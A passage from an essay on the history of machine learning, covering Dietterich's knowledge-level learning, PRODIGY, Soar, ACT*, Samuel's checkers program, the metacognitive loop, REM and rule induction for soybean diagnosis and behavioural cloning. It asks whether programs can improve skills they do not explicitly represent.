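In *Learning at the Knowledge Level*, Dietterich (1986) made this difference precise. He used Allen Newell's proposal to describe a program by its goals and knowledge while ignoring how it stores or processes them. Under this idealised description, a program counts as knowing everything that follows logically from its knowledge, however long that would take to work out.

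A program has gained knowledge if what it knows after learning settles every question that its earlier knowledge settled and at least one more. Dietterich used the term "symbol level learning" for cases where a program works more efficiently but its knowledge stays the same.

His example was a database containing the facts that all men are mortal and that Socrates is a man. Adding "Socrates is mortal" would contribute no new knowledge, because it already follows from those facts. But the database does not determine whether Homer is mortal until somebody adds that Homer is a man, which is new knowledge from outside. A program that only draws logical conclusions can gain new knowledge only in this way, whereas an inductive program can also infer a general rule that its information does not imply.

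Dietterich pointed out that a program can make such leaps without new information. He imagined one that generates random sentences and believes any that are consistent with its other beliefs. Its knowledge grows by his definition, and he also thought that AM, which received no outside information, knew more when it finished than when it started. But a random sentence can be consistent with everything a program believes and still be false, so adding beliefs doesn't necessarily improve the program. Unlike the random program, AM had heuristics for judging its inventions, though these measured how useful and interesting a concept seemed.

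Explanation-based learning is symbol level learning, even though it uses a self-model. PRODIGY, a planning program, shows this most clearly because it came close to being reflective. In *Strategies for Learning Search Control Rules*, Minton and Carbonell described how it learned from an explicit theory of its task and its own problem solver. It could explain why a decision had failed, then write a rule to avoid repeating it. If a robot picked up a box and then needed a free hand to open the door, PRODIGY might learn from that one failure to reject picking up a box while the door is shut. But as Zito-Wolf (1991) noted in *Learning Search Control Knowledge*, a review of Steven Minton's book on the program, everything it learned in this way had to follow from the theories it already had.

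This is the best support in the record for the argument about articulated competence. No matter how thoroughly a program analyzes a complete and accurate description of itself, it can deduce only what that description implies.

The result was more than a gain in speed, though. By Dietterich's definition, anyone who knows the rules of chess already knows how to play perfectly, so a grandmaster learns nothing from years of practice. He found this unsatisfying and instead treated the player as two systems, one that could in principle work out everything from the rules and one that stores familiar positions. The second system gains knowledge, even though the player as a whole does not.

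When a program has limited time, efficiency can determine whether it solves a problem at all. Suppose a planner chooses among ten actions at each of six steps, which gives 10⁶, or a million, possible plans. If learned rules reject all but three actions at each step, only 3⁶, or 729, plans remain. A planner with time to examine a thousand plans could previously examine one in every thousand, and can now examine all that remain. It may solve problems it could not solve before, although it has gained no knowledge in Dietterich's sense.

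### When correct rules make a program slower

Gains on that scale are hard to get because a program has to test a rule's conditions whenever the rule might apply, even if it turns out not to. This testing can take more time than the rule saves, which researchers call the utility problem. Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987), in *Acquiring effective search control rules*, therefore required that a rule's total benefits outweigh the total time spent testing it.

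We can estimate a rule's average benefit by multiplying the time it saves when it applies by how often it applies, then subtracting the time it takes to test. Suppose a rule saves 200 milliseconds, applies once in 50 decisions and takes 5 milliseconds to test. Its average benefit is 200/50 − 5 = −1 millisecond per decision, so it slows the program down even though it is correct. A hundred such rules would add a tenth of a second to the average decision.

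Minton made PRODIGY track how much time each rule took to use and how much it saved, and discard rules that took more time than they saved. According to Zito-Wolf, it typically kept only about 20% of the rules it learned. With these it solved problems two to three times as fast, close to the improvement from hand-written rules. The problems involved stacking blocks, moving a robot between rooms and scheduling jobs in a workshop. Rejecting bad choices early should save more and more time as problems get harder, but Zito-Wolf could not see this clearly in the results.

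PRODIGY's estimates of its rules' value were also unreliable. In *COMPOSER*, Gratch and DeJong (1992) reported that PRODIGY could learn rules that left the planner up to ten times slower than if it had learned nothing. They attributed this to PRODIGY estimating a rule's time savings from a single example and ignoring how rules affect one another. If two rules both keep the planner out of the same dead end, PRODIGY might count the full saving for each, although the second saves nothing and still takes time to test.

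While PRODIGY's planner solved a problem, Gratch and DeJong's own program, COMPOSER, recorded when each candidate rule would have applied, without letting the rule affect the search. It then compared the time the rule would have saved with the time spent checking whether it applied. COMPOSER adopted a rule only when the evidence gave about 90% confidence that it helped. It then collected new evidence on the remaining candidates, because their value depends on the rules already in use.

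None of the four other methods of choosing rules that were tested produced a faster planner than COMPOSER did on any of the three kinds of problem. On one kind, COMPOSER adopted no rules, while three of the other methods adopted rules that made the planner far slower.

Gratch and DeJong wrote that they would ideally have had a model of the planner that could predict a rule's value, but that such a model was hard to provide for anything as complicated as PRODIGY. COMPOSER therefore relied on measurement. PRODIGY's self-model was unusually detailed but still had a gap. Its theory could prove that a rule was correct, but finding out whether the rule was worth having required timing the planner. The planner got faster through changes whose effect on its speed it could not derive from its self-model, which counts against the premise that a program can improve only what its self-model covers.

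### Soar and rules that nobody reads

PRODIGY could at least read the rules it learned. Soar, which John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom developed as a general theory of intelligence, could not. It learned by chunking, which turns the result of some problem solving into a new rule. Suppose Soar is guiding a delivery van and comes to a junction:

1. None of its rules settles which way to turn, so Soar sets up a subgoal of choosing.
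2. It considers each turn, finds that the left-hand road is too narrow for the van, and chooses right.
3. Soar traces the choice back to the facts that it depended on and that were there before the subgoal. These include the widths of the van and the road, but not the colour of the van.
4. It creates a rule with those facts as conditions and the choice as the action: if the road on the left is narrower than the van and there is a road on the right, turn right.
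5. At the next such junction the rule applies at once, and Soar does not need the subgoal.

Chunking was built into Soar and ran after every result of every subgoal. Rosenbloom and Aasman stressed that nothing Soar knew could change how chunking worked. Soar compiled the new rules into a form that it could run but not examine, so they thought chunking was in some ways more like learning in a neural network than like explanation-based learning.

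Soar therefore improved without a metalevel that read its rules and determined how to edit them. Chunking does use an explicit record of the problem solving, as a defender of the argument could point out, but only the chunking mechanism can use that record. Soar cannot reason about it, just as a person cannot inspect the prediction her brain uses to correct a hand movement.

Soar's inability to read its own rules did make some kinds of learning harder. When Rosenbloom and Aasman taught Soar the meaning of "good", they had to put the definition in a rule's action, so that running the rule brought the definition into Soar's working memory, where other rules could use it. If they had put it in the rule's conditions, Soar could have recognised good objects but never retrieved the definition to revise it. To combine definitions with explanations, they had to give Soar another set of rules that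 it could read, and a way to interpret them. Soar could get faster at a skill without reading its rules, but it needed an explicit version of a concept to revise it by reasoning.

At the junction, chunking gave Soar nothing beyond what problem solving had already produced. The learned rule will apply at junctions the van has never visited, but Soar would have reached the same answer there by considering each turn. *On the Masking Effect*, by Tambe and Rosenbloom, describes how learned rules can even make the answers worse. Once a learned rule provides a solution, the program may never find a better one that its original problem solving could have reached. A van that has learnt one workable route might keep using it and miss a short cut.

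Rosenbloom and Aasman showed that chunking can store new knowledge if the problem solving can use claims the program has not yet accepted. Their example was a system that classifies dolphins as fish. When told that Fred, a dolphin, is warm-blooded, the system can explain this by supposing that dolphins are mammals and that mammals are warm-blooded. It could have constructed this explanation before, but it would have had little reason to accept it. The new fact provides a reason, and the system stores what it has learnt as a rule.

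This is a gain in knowledge by Dietterich's definition, but the fact about Fred came from outside, and the system made the leap about mammals during explicit problem solving. Rosenbloom and Aasman likewise found that when Soar learned from examples, chunking stored the generalisations but did not make them.

### ACT* and the forgotten door code

In the early 1980s, the psychologist John Anderson developed ACT*, a theory of skill learning that a computer could run. It separated facts, which a person can state, from procedures, which are if-then rules that a person can carry out but not inspect. A beginner has the instructions for a task as facts and uses general procedures to follow them. With practice, a process called knowledge compilation turns the facts into procedures for that task.

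Suppose a new employee learns that the code for the office door is 4719:

1. At first she follows a general rule for entering any code: recall the next digit and press it. She has to bring each digit to mind.
2. Proceduralisation builds the digits into rules of their own, such as "to open the office door, press 4 first". She no longer has to recall that digit.
3. Composition joins rules that regularly follow one another, until one rule has her press 4, 7, 1 and 9 in a single sequence.

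Compilation leaves the original fact in memory, but because she no longer uses it, she may forget it. She can then open the door every morning but be unable to tell a colleague the code unless she watches her own fingers.

This works out Feigenbaum's view of expertise in detail and offers an explanation of why surgeons leave out so many steps when they teach. It also shows that a skill can be tacit even if it began as a complete set of instructions.

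Compilation makes the employee faster at entering the code, and she can talk to someone while she does it because she no longer has to keep the code in mind. It does not let her open any door she couldn't open before. Like Soar's van, she has mostly stored the results of something she could already do explicitly.

Anderson's theory also included a process called tuning, which works on the procedures themselves. Tuning can make a rule more general, restrict a rule that has been giving bad results, or strengthen one that works. Through tuning, an employee who has learned to open several doors might acquire a rule that also works on a new door that no instruction mentioned, without first turning her procedures back into facts.

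If ACT* is right about people, they can extend a skill that they cannot report. Experiments on people have to settle whether it is right, but the argument about programs depends only on Anderson having specified the process in computational terms. A symbolic program can have a mechanism that changes competence the program cannot inspect.

### How far were the programs confined?

| Program | What it represented explicitly | What it changed | What stayed fixed | What it gained |
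|---|---|---|---|---|
| HACKER | Plans, their purposes and types of bug | Its procedures and warnings | The list of bug types | New procedures, and fewer repeated mistakes |
| AM | Mathematical concepts and heuristics | Its concepts | Its heuristics | New concepts, until its heuristics ran out |
| EURISKO | Concepts and heuristics, divided into slots | Both, including heuristics for making changes | A small amount of protected code | New heuristics and a winning fleet, with Lenat's help |
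| PRODIGY | Its task and its own problem solver | Rules for choosing what to do | Both theories | Two to three times the speed, at best |
| Soar | Problems, but not the rules it learned | Its rules, by adding new ones | The chunking process | Speed, and new knowledge when given examples |
| ACT* | Facts, but not procedures | Its procedures | The processes of compilation and tuning | Speed, and some ability to handle new cases |

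HACKER, AM, EURISKO and PRODIGY made their changes almost entirely to things they represented explicitly, although they could add to what they represented. PRODIGY also needed measurements of its speed that no self-model supplied. Soar and ACT* improved by adding rules that they could not read, but those rules mostly did faster what explicit problem solving had already done. None of the six came near the sort of perceptual skill that Dreyfus had in mind, such as a baker's feel for dough.

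The argument predicts a record like this, but so do other explanations, such as a shortage of information. AM and PRODIGY received little or nothing from the world beyond what their designers had given them, and no amount of self-knowledge would have supplied the missing information. Soar gained knowledge when somebody gave it examples.

Limited computing power could explain much of what happened to AM and EURISKO. Suppose one edit in 10,000 produces a good heuristic. A program that tests a hundred edits a day will find one about every hundred days, and its designer may well conclude that it has run out of ideas. A program with the same self-model that tests a million edits a day will find about a hundred good heuristics daily.

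Computing power explains less about PRODIGY. A faster computer would solve more problems in the same time, but it would speed up both the search and the testing of rules, so a rule that took longer to test than it saved in search would probably still slow the program down. Nor would a faster computer let PRODIGY learn anything that its theories did not imply.

Researchers would have had to run AM for much longer, and again with its concepts in a less convenient notation, to find out which explanation is right. Dietterich complained in an online post that nobody had done the necessary follow-up studies. He considered AM a success for what it did but a failure of method, because researchers had not established why it worked or why it stopped.

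## Can a program improve a skill without representing it?

The symbolic programs mostly improved by working on descriptions, although Soar and ACT* added rules they could not read. A program can also learn by changing numbers and measuring how its results change, which more directly tests the premise that a program can improve only what it explicitly represents.

### What a learner needs

A program that learns from results needs three things:

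- something it can vary
- a performance measure
- a way to assign credit, which means working out which of the things it varied helped or harmed the result

Suppose a bakery's oven has a controller that sets temperature, steam and time, and customers score each loaf out of ten. If the controller raises all three settings and the score falls from 7 to 5, the score doesn't show which change caused the drop. The controller could assign credit by changing one setting at a time and keeping each change that raises the average score. It could do this without a description of good bread or of how steam affects a crust.

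McCarthy objected that very few random changes to a program do anything useful. Changing a setting is more promising than changing a line of code, because a small change to a setting usually has a small effect. A slightly better score therefore suggests which way to adjust the setting next.

### How Samuel's program learned

Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, reported that a computer could learn, in eight or ten hours of play, to play better checkers (draughts) than the person who programmed it. His program looked a few moves ahead and scored each position it could reach using a weighted sum of board features, such as how freely each side could move. It then worked backwards from these scores, assuming that its opponent would always choose the move worst for the program.

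To learn, the program needed a way to check its scores, but it had only its own scoring method to check them with. Samuel got around this by comparing two scores for the same position, one computed from the board as it stood (the static score) and one computed by looking ahead. He expected the look-ahead score to be more accurate because it came from positions nearer the end of the game. The program could therefore adjust its weights to bring the static score closer to the look-ahead score.

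In a simplified modern form, one adjustment works like this:

1. A position has two features with values 1 and 3, and their weights are 4 and 1. The static score is 4 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 7.
2. The program looks ahead and gets a score of 9, so the static score was 2 too low.
3. It changes each weight by the learning rate × the error × the value of the feature. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights rise by 0.1 × 2 × 1 = 0.2 and 0.1 × 2 × 3 = 0.6.
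4. The new weights are 4.2 and 1.6, and the new static score is 4.2 × 1 + 1.6 × 3 = 9.

Credit assignment happens in the third step. The second weight changes three times as much as the first because changing it by the same amount affects the score three times as much. The new score matches the target exactly only because of the numbers in this example. With a learning rate of 0.05, the new score would have been 8. Small steps are often safer, since the program has to use the same weights for every other position.

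Samuel's own method was cruder and had no learning rate. For each feature, the program tracked how well the sign of its contribution to the score matched the sign of the error. The program gave the largest weight to the feature with the strongest correlation and set the other weights relative to it, using powers of two. For example, if one feature's correlation was three times another's, its weight was 2³ = 8 times as large. A negative correlation reversed the sign of a feature's weight.

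The program also varied which features it used. It had 38 to choose from and used 16 at a time. After each move, the feature with the weakest correlation got a mark against it. A feature with eight marks went to the back of the reserve list, and another took its place.

Samuel had the program play against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha changed its weights as it played, while Beta kept its weights fixed during each game. If Alpha won, Beta copied Alpha's weights. If Alpha failed to win three times, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero to move it away from a bad set of weights.

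In its first seven games, the program played extremely badly. By the third group of seven, some fairly good amateurs called it tricky but beatable, and after 28 games people described it as better than average. The learning was erratic, and at least 20 different features had the largest weight at some point.

The program ignored small errors, so it credited the position just before a spectacular move, even though quieter earlier moves had made that move possible. Samuel changed it to wait until the error had grown large enough and then correct the score of the earlier position. He admitted that this might sometimes credit a position that was too early.

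After this and other changes, Alpha won 18 games, lost four and drew six in a second series, compared with 16 wins and 12 losses in the first. Samuel warned that the two results were not strictly comparable, partly because a programming error had stopped Beta from adopting Alpha's weights during part of the second series. Beating Beta also shows only that Alpha was the better of the two, so the amateurs' opinions, though less precise, are better evidence that the program had learnt to play checkers well.

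### What Samuel had to supply

Samuel set the program's goal by fixing the weight for being ahead in pieces, which the program could not change. He pointed out that if he had reversed the weight's sign, the program would have learnt to play better and better "give-away" checkers, in which the aim is to lose one's pieces.

This fixed weight also prevented a trivial solution. A program that only has to make its two scores agree could count the squares on the board. The scores would always match because the number of squares never changes, but the program would learn nothing about checkers. EURISKO needed protected code for a similar reason.

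Samuel also supplied the features, because he had found no satisfactory way for the program to invent them. Many were loosely related to ideas that expert players used, but he could not define some of the experts' concepts well enough to program them. Other features had nothing to do with the usual wisdom about checkers, and he found them more or less by accident. One measured how the pieces were spread around a diagonal of the board.

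If two positions have the same value for every feature, the program gives them the same static score, whatever its weights are. The houseplant program likewise cannot distinguish cases with identical records, but this program may find a difference by looking ahead.

Samuel's 1959 checkers program did not follow rules obtained from checkers masters, although an essay by Dreyfus and Dreyfus described his program as an expert system that did. Samuel wrote that he had consistently resisted giving it standard openings or other human knowledge of how to play. The essay's account of the program's limits is better supported. It reported that the program once beat a state champion, who then beat it in six games by mail. According to Samuel, after 35 years of work the program could beat any amateur and give better players a good contest.

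A defender of the premise could say that the program did represent its skill explicitly, as a list of named features and weights that anyone could read and that the learning procedure edited. But nothing in the program stated why mobility mattered or when to give up a piece, and it improved without working out either. If such a list counts as an explicit representation, then a program can represent a skill explicitly even when nobody can state the skill as rules. The premise could still hold, but it would no longer support the conclusion that a program can improve only what somebody has articulated.

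### Learning special cases

Samuel also tried a version that memorised positions and their scores instead of adjusting weights. When the program met a saved position while looking ahead, it could use the saved score. If that score had come from looking three moves ahead, and the position was itself three moves ahead, the program was in effect looking six moves ahead.

The program saved about 53,000 positions and discarded those it had not used for some time. It learnt to play the opening very well and to recognise most winning and losing endings many moves in advance, but its middle-game play hardly improved. Samuel rated it a rather better-than-average novice. He estimated that it would need at least 20 times as many positions, or more than a million, to improve significantly in the middle game.

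Samuel's program had slightly more cases than the 50,000 types of position that the Dreyfus brothers credited to a chess master, but it was still a novice. It needed an exact match, except that it treated some mirror images as the same. A master's "type" covers many positions, including some she has never seen. A large store of special cases is therefore not enough for expertise, because the learner also has to recognise which differences between cases matter.

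### Neural networks and the Dreyfus brothers

A neural network can learn features that nobody supplied. It calculates intermediate numbers between the input and the output, and training adjusts the weights that produce them. To adjust a weight near the input, the training procedure has to calculate how that weight affects an output several steps later.

The usual procedure, called backpropagation, relies on the chain rule from calculus. Suppose a very small network multiplies an input of 2 by a weight of 3, which gives 6, and then multiplies that by a weight of 0.5, which gives an output of 3. Increasing the first weight raises the intermediate number by twice as much, and the output rises by half of that. The output therefore rises by 2 × 0.5 = 1 times the increase in the weight, so raising the weight from 3 to 3.1 raises the output from 3 to 3.1. The same method works for a network with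 a vast number of weights, and nobody needs to know what the intermediate numbers stand for.

Stuart Dreyfus contributed to the mathematics behind this method. Henry Kelley and Arthur Bryson had developed a similar procedure for problems in control theory, such as steering a system along the best path. In 1962 Dreyfus published a simpler derivation of that procedure using only the chain rule, and in 1990 he wrote about its connection to neural networks.

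In the brothers' account of how people become experts, the brain learns from good and bad results and gradually sorts situations into classes that call for the same action. Training a network on its results is a similar process, so it can produce skill without a theory of the skill.

The success of these networks does not show that human experts learn in the same way. A network's weights might also come to work like abstract rules about simple features, as the brothers accepted in 1980 could happen in the brain. Successful networks therefore support the brothers' claim that learning without theory is possible, but not their claim that an expert's skill contains no rules.

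The brothers were also pessimistic about machines. In their later essay, they predicted that before the end of the twentieth century researchers would abandon the attempt to make computers intelligent "by using rules and features". A network that learns its own features does not contradict that prediction. The brothers could even have welcomed the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati's explanation in Communications of the ACM. He writes that people can recognise faces and objects but have no conscious theory of how they do it, so programmers could not write the knowledge down. Computers became good at such tasks when they had plenty of labelled examples to learn from.

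These successes do refute the broader claim that a computer cannot acquire a skill unless somebody can state it. The computer still follows explicit instructions at every step, but these are for multiplying and adjusting numbers and need not include any rule for recognising a face. This was already true to a lesser extent of Samuel's program. It improved without caring whether it won, although Stuart Dreyfus saw such indifference as an obstacle for machines.

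### Steering a learner without understanding it

A program can learn from results without having a metalevel that reasons about its learning. In *The metacognitive loop I*, Michael Anderson (not the John Anderson who developed ACT*), Oates and colleagues (2006) added such a metalevel to an existing learning method. Their metacognitive loop detects a problem, assesses it and guides the response.

They argued that a system can often do better just by noticing a problem, even if it cannot work out the cause. In one of their examples, a robot vehicle in a race ran into a fence its sensors could not detect. It registered no obstacle, so it kept trying to drive forward until somebody had to shut it down. If it had expected to make progress and checked whether it did, it could have stopped or tried something else.

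The researchers tested the loop with Q-learning, which estimates the value of taking each action in each situation. After an action, the algorithm moves its old estimate toward the sum of any immediate reward and the discounted value of the best next action. Suppose the old estimate is 4, there is no immediate reward, and the best next action has a value of 10. With the researchers' discount of 0.9, the sum is 9. Their learning rate of 0.5 moves the estimate halfway from 4 to 9, to 6.5.

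The learner moved around a grid of 64 squares with a reward in each of two opposite corners, and some rewards were negative. After 10,000 moves, the researchers changed the rewards. They tested 22 changes, with 20 runs of each. The learner kept updating its estimates, and 5% of the time it moved at random to explore.

The simplest metalevel tracked the learner's expected rewards. After three results that didn't match them, it discarded everything the learner had learnt and started again. Other versions detected more kinds of problem, such as a long wait between rewards, or made the learner explore more. The most sophisticated version estimated how serious the change was and chose between starting again and exploring. In the table, a score of 1 means collecting rewards at the best possible average rate.

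| Version | What it did after three surprises | Average score after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Q-learning | Nothing | 0.530 |
| Simple loop | Started again | 0.545 |
| Sensitive loop | Started again, after watching for more kinds of problem | 0.546 |
| Steady exploration | Moved at random 80% of the time for 2,000 moves | 0.510 |
| Decaying exploration | Began at 80% random moves and gradually reduced this | 0.526 |
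| Sophisticated loop | Started again or explored, depending on the problem | 0.567 |

The best version scored a modest 7% or so higher than standard Q-learning. It might do less well on other kinds of change, because the researchers developed it after seeing how simpler versions did on the same kinds. The simple loop had a much larger advantage after big changes. After small ones, it did worse than standard Q-learning because it discarded knowledge that was still mostly correct.

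The ranking also depended on the period over which performance was measured. Steady exploration had the lowest average over all 10,000 moves, but in the last 2,000 it scored 0.70, compared with 0.60 for standard Q-learning. Exploration reduced the learner's rewards at first and increased them later, so a metalevel that evaluated it too early would have rejected a method that eventually worked well.

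The metalevel had only expectations about rewards and a few responses that the researchers had chosen. It had no description of how to get from one corner of the grid to the other, but it could still improve the learner's performance. This contradicts the premise that a metalevel can improve only the competence it represents.

But the metalevel's lack of knowledge also caused failures. The learner avoided corners that used to carry a penalty, so it could take a long time to find a reward that the researchers had since put in one. The metalevel could not respond to a change that never affected the rewards it monitored. It also did not get better at improving the learner, because its tests and responses stayed as the researchers had written them.

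### Combining a self-model with trial and error

William Murdock and Ashok Goel, at the Georgia Institute of Technology, developed REM, a program with a much more detailed self-model. The self-model described a program's tasks, the methods for doing them and the knowledge they used. In *Model-Based Reflection for Agent Evolution* (2000), Murdock compared repairing a program through its self-model with learning by trial and error.

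REM's task was to assemble a simulated roof from boards and screws. Each new board blocked access to the screws for the boards before it, so only one order worked: place two boards, screw them together, then add and fasten one board at a time. REM already had a program called ADDAM, which planned how to take devices apart, and a model of how ADDAM worked. It also had a statement that assembly was the reverse of disassembly. It adapted ADDAM as follows:

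1. From the model, REM identified places where it might need to reverse ADDAM's method. It could reverse each action when ADDAM added it to a plan, so that "unscrew" became "screw". It could also reverse the order of the actions, or reverse each action when ADDAM came to carry it out.
2. Some of these changes conflicted. If REM reversed an action both in the plan and when carrying it out, "unscrew" became "screw" and then "unscrew" again.
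3. The self-model was not detailed enough for REM to work out that the changes would cancel. REM therefore left the choice open.
4. It ran the modified program and used Q-learning to find a combination of changes that assembled the roof.

If each of the three changes is a yes-or-no choice, there are only 2³ = 8 combinations to try. Q-learning on its own, by contrast, had to choose among all possible actions at every stage of building the roof. The self-model made the problem small enough for trial and error, which then chose between the combinations that the self-model could not decide between.

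Murdock compared this method with Q-learning alone and with Graphplan, a program that plans by reasoning about the conditions and effects of actions. As the number of boards increased, the times for Q-learning alone and Graphplan each rose by several orders of magnitude, while the time for the combined method stayed fairly steady. Murdock plotted the times on a logarithmic graph but did not list them.

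The comparison favoured REM in two ways. First, Murdock ran each method only once at each roof size, stopping when it found a solution. He acknowledged that this was particularly unfair to Q-learning, which could not use what it had learnt. When he repeated problems in further experiments, Q-learning did somewhat better, but his general conclusion stayed the same. Second, the combined method had ADDAM's knowledge of disassembly, which the other methods lacked. The results show that a self-model can help a program reuse what it already knows, but not that self-knowledge is better than learning when both start with the same information.

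On an easier roof, where new boards did not get in the way, Graphplan was faster than the combined method because adapting ADDAM took time and the problem was simple enough to solve without it.

*Meta-Case-Based Reasoning*, a later paper about REM, is subtitled "Self-Improvement through Self-Understanding". REM did need some self-understanding to adapt ADDAM, and Murdock stated that a method must be explicitly represented before this kind of repair can change it. This is what we would expect from the argument about articulated competence. But the self-model could be incomplete, because REM could learn the remaining choices from their results.

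### The difficulty of giving advice

A program that learns a skill without a description of it can be hard to teach in any other way. In his Communications of the ACM essay, Kambhampati objected to systems that learn everything from data, even when people could tell them what they need to know. He compared them to a new employee who refuses to read the company's standard procedures and insists on working them out by watching. The employee might notice something the procedures leave out, but watching is a very inefficient way to learn the job.

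One of his examples was a system that learned to solve Rubik's Cube from billions of examples, although the puzzle's rules are simple. He had also heard that companies turn their written procedures into training data so that a system can relearn them. Dreyfus described the reverse problem, in which an expert cannot put his knowledge into rules. Here people already have good rules, but the system cannot use them.

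After 28 games, Samuel's checkers program still could not win an ending with two kings against one when the single king was in the double corner. A person could explain the winning method to another player, but to teach it to the program, someone would have had to write a new feature or change the code. McCarthy had proposed the advice taker to avoid this kind of reprogramming.

Kambhampati also thought that a lack of shared concepts made learned systems difficult to check. He cited a commercial system for detecting melanoma, a skin cancer, that misjudged harmless moles when they had surgical pen marks beside them. A doctor would know to ignore the ink, but she cannot tell the system to do the same if it has no concept of ink that she can refer to.

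Learning from data does not necessarily prevent a program from taking advice. Language models acquire their skills through training, and people can advise them in ordinary sentences. Kambhampati allowed that systems based purely on learning might eventually be able to communicate through explicit knowledge, since people do so with brains made of neurons. His stronger point is that a program can learn well from results and still have no way to learn from what people already know.

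### Faults that self-play can miss

Self-play gives a program a ready supply of opponents, but they tend to share its weaknesses. Alpha and Beta chose from the same features and often had similar weights. If both misjudged a certain kind of position, Beta could not exploit Alpha's mistake, so Alpha might never lose because of it, and its performance measure would then not prompt a correction.

Samuel also worried that Alpha could reach a point where every small change to its weights made it play worse, even though a very different set would have been better. To help it escape, the program set the largest weight to zero after repeated failures. Samuel could also return the program to an earlier state by hand.

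Opponents who played badly caused a different problem. If the opponent blundered, the looked-ahead score went up, and the program adjusted its weights as if its earlier score had been too low. This might give more weight to features that had nothing to do with the improvement. Samuel reduced this effect by making more limited changes when a position turned out better than its earlier score had indicated.

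As an outside check, he compared the program's ratings with moves from masters' games. He counted the legal moves that the program rated below the master's choice (L) and above it (H), then calculated (L − H)/(L + H). If the program rated six moves lower and two higher, the score was (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. A score of 1 would mean that the program always rated the master's move highest.

This check can reveal mistakes that Alpha and Beta share, if the masters' games include the positions where those mistakes occur. In a sequel, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, Samuel reported a better way of learning from such games. He also replaced the weighted sum with tables that could score combinations of features. He thought the new methods were much better, but the program still could not outplay checkers masters.

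## Can a tacit skill be made explicit afterwards, and does that help?

A skill shows in behaviour, which anyone can record, so a program could collect examples of what an expert does, or of what it does itself, and look for rules that give the same answers. The rules might be useful even if something different produces the behaviour. This possibility challenges the argument against reflective programs, which assumes that a program cannot extend its self-model to cover a skill the model leaves out.

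Since the late 1960s, researchers have tried to make experts' tacit skills explicit, and some have compared the results with what the experts could explain on their own.

### Two sets of rules for soybean diseases

The computer scientist Ryszard Michalski and his colleagues at the University of Illinois produced two sets of rules for diagnosing soybean diseases. Michalski and R. L. Chilausky published a comparison of the two in 1980. In *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois*, Michalski, Davis and colleagues later described a program that used both sets. The program covered 17 diseases and described each plant and its surroundings using 41 features, such as the month, rainfall and the condition of the leaves.

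The researchers wrote one set of rules by asking plant pathologists how they made their diagnoses and formalizing the answers. A computer derived the other set from a few hundred cases that pathologists had diagnosed. This kind of induction needs only the experts' decisions, not their reasons.

The experts' rules were fairly subtle. Their rule for powdery mildew has three important signs: the month is August or September, the leaves are abnormal, and mildew is growing on the upper surface. It also has two supporting signs, low rainfall and a normal or high temperature. The important signs make up 80% of the score and the supporting signs 20%. A plant with all the important signs and one supporting sign therefore scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. If the same plant has six of the seven important signs of downy mildew and one of its two supporting signs, it scores 0.79 for that disease. The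 program would list powdery mildew first and downy mildew as an alternative.

The researchers tried both sets of rules on 340 cases.

| Result | Rules the experts stated | Rules induced from cases |
|---|---|---|
| First suggestion was correct | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| Correct disease was among the suggestions | 96.9% | 100% |
| Program made no diagnosis | 2.1% | 0% |
| Average number of suggestions | 2.90 | 2.64 |

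The experts' rules nearly always suggested the right disease, but in about a quarter of cases they ranked another disease at least as high. The experts could apparently say which signs went with which disease but had more trouble saying how to weigh them. The researchers may have caused some of the trouble by assuming the 80% and 20% weights.

Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, told the story in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems* (1985) with different figures, which he took from a 1976 paper. He reported that the induced rules misdiagnosed only one of 376 new cases, while the rules of the plant pathologist Barry Jacobsen were right 83% of the time. Jacobsen worked hard on his rules and got them to 93%, but eventually adopted the computer's rules for his own reference.

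According to Michie's figures, Jacobsen cut his errors from 17% to 7% by revising what he had said. So the part of his skill he could put into words was not fixed, even before he borrowed anything from the computer.

Bloedorn and Edwards (1992) later reported in *Soybean data explanation* that Marion Edwards could not reproduce the results for the experts' rules using a public copy of the data. That copy seems to have been faulty, so her failure is weak evidence against the original result. It listed 144 plants as having normal stems but having fallen over, probably because somebody had swapped the codes for "yes" and "no".

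But Edwards also found that the two rules for phyllosticta leaf spot disagreed about rainfall. The experts' rule required normal or high rainfall, and the induced rule required normal or low rainfall. The public data agreed with the induced rule, while another set of cases from Michalski agreed with the experts. Edwards could not tell which was correct. If the public data were wrong, the induced rule would have included the mistake and still scored well on any test cases that contained it.

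### How a copy can outperform the original

Michie thought that induction could get around the difficulty of extracting rules from experts. He reported that tests at his Edinburgh laboratory had shown that the more complex a skill is, the less of it an expert can put into words. He called the results conclusive but gave no figures. He also observed that experts usually train apprentices by showing them a carefully chosen series of examples rather than by reciting rules, and he thought a computer could learn in the same way.

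In Michie's experience, experts could easily name the features that mattered, though they often included some unnecessary ones. However, they could not say how they combined these features into a decision. Induction from examples supplied rules for doing this, and the expert could then read the rules and provide more examples wherever they looked wrong. One system built this way diagnosed faults in large electrical transformers and agreed with the expert it had learnt from in all 30 test cases.

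Michie also copied physical skills from examples, a method he called behavioural cloning. In *Problem Decomposition and the Learning of Skills*, he recalled an experiment that he and R. A. Chambers had reported in 1969. A person balanced a pole on a moving cart by pushing the cart left or right. Their program, BOXES, sorted the situations into "boxes" and counted the person's left and right pushes in each. It then always made the push that the person had made more often in that box.

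Chambers and Michie pointed out that a program that copies a person could perform better than she does. Suppose that a run takes 100 pushes, that she pushes the right way 95% of the time in every situation, and that one wrong push drops the pole. Her chance of completing the run is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. Once the program has seen enough examples, it will choose the right push every time, because that is what she usually does. But if she usually pushes the wrong way in some situation, the program will always push the wrong way there.

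According to a review that Michie cited, researchers had since made successful clones of people balancing poles, flying simulated aircraft, operating simulated cranes and scheduling telephone lines. In each task, some clones outperformed the people they copied. But the method did not reliably produce good clones, and the clones often failed when the task changed. The clones gave some insight into how people controlled the system, but did not clearly represent cause and effect or the person's goals.

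A later version of the pole-balancing task shows why goals matter. The score depended mainly on how often the cart crossed the middle of the track. A program recorded an expert's play and turned it into a decision tree, a branching series of questions that ends in an action. This clone kept the cart near the middle, as the expert had, but scored badly because it balanced the pole so steadily that the cart seldom crossed the middle. The expert's small errors and corrections had been carrying the cart back and forth. A metalevel that represented the goal could have detected the problem at once, but the recordings contained only situations and pushes.

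### When the rules make no sense to people

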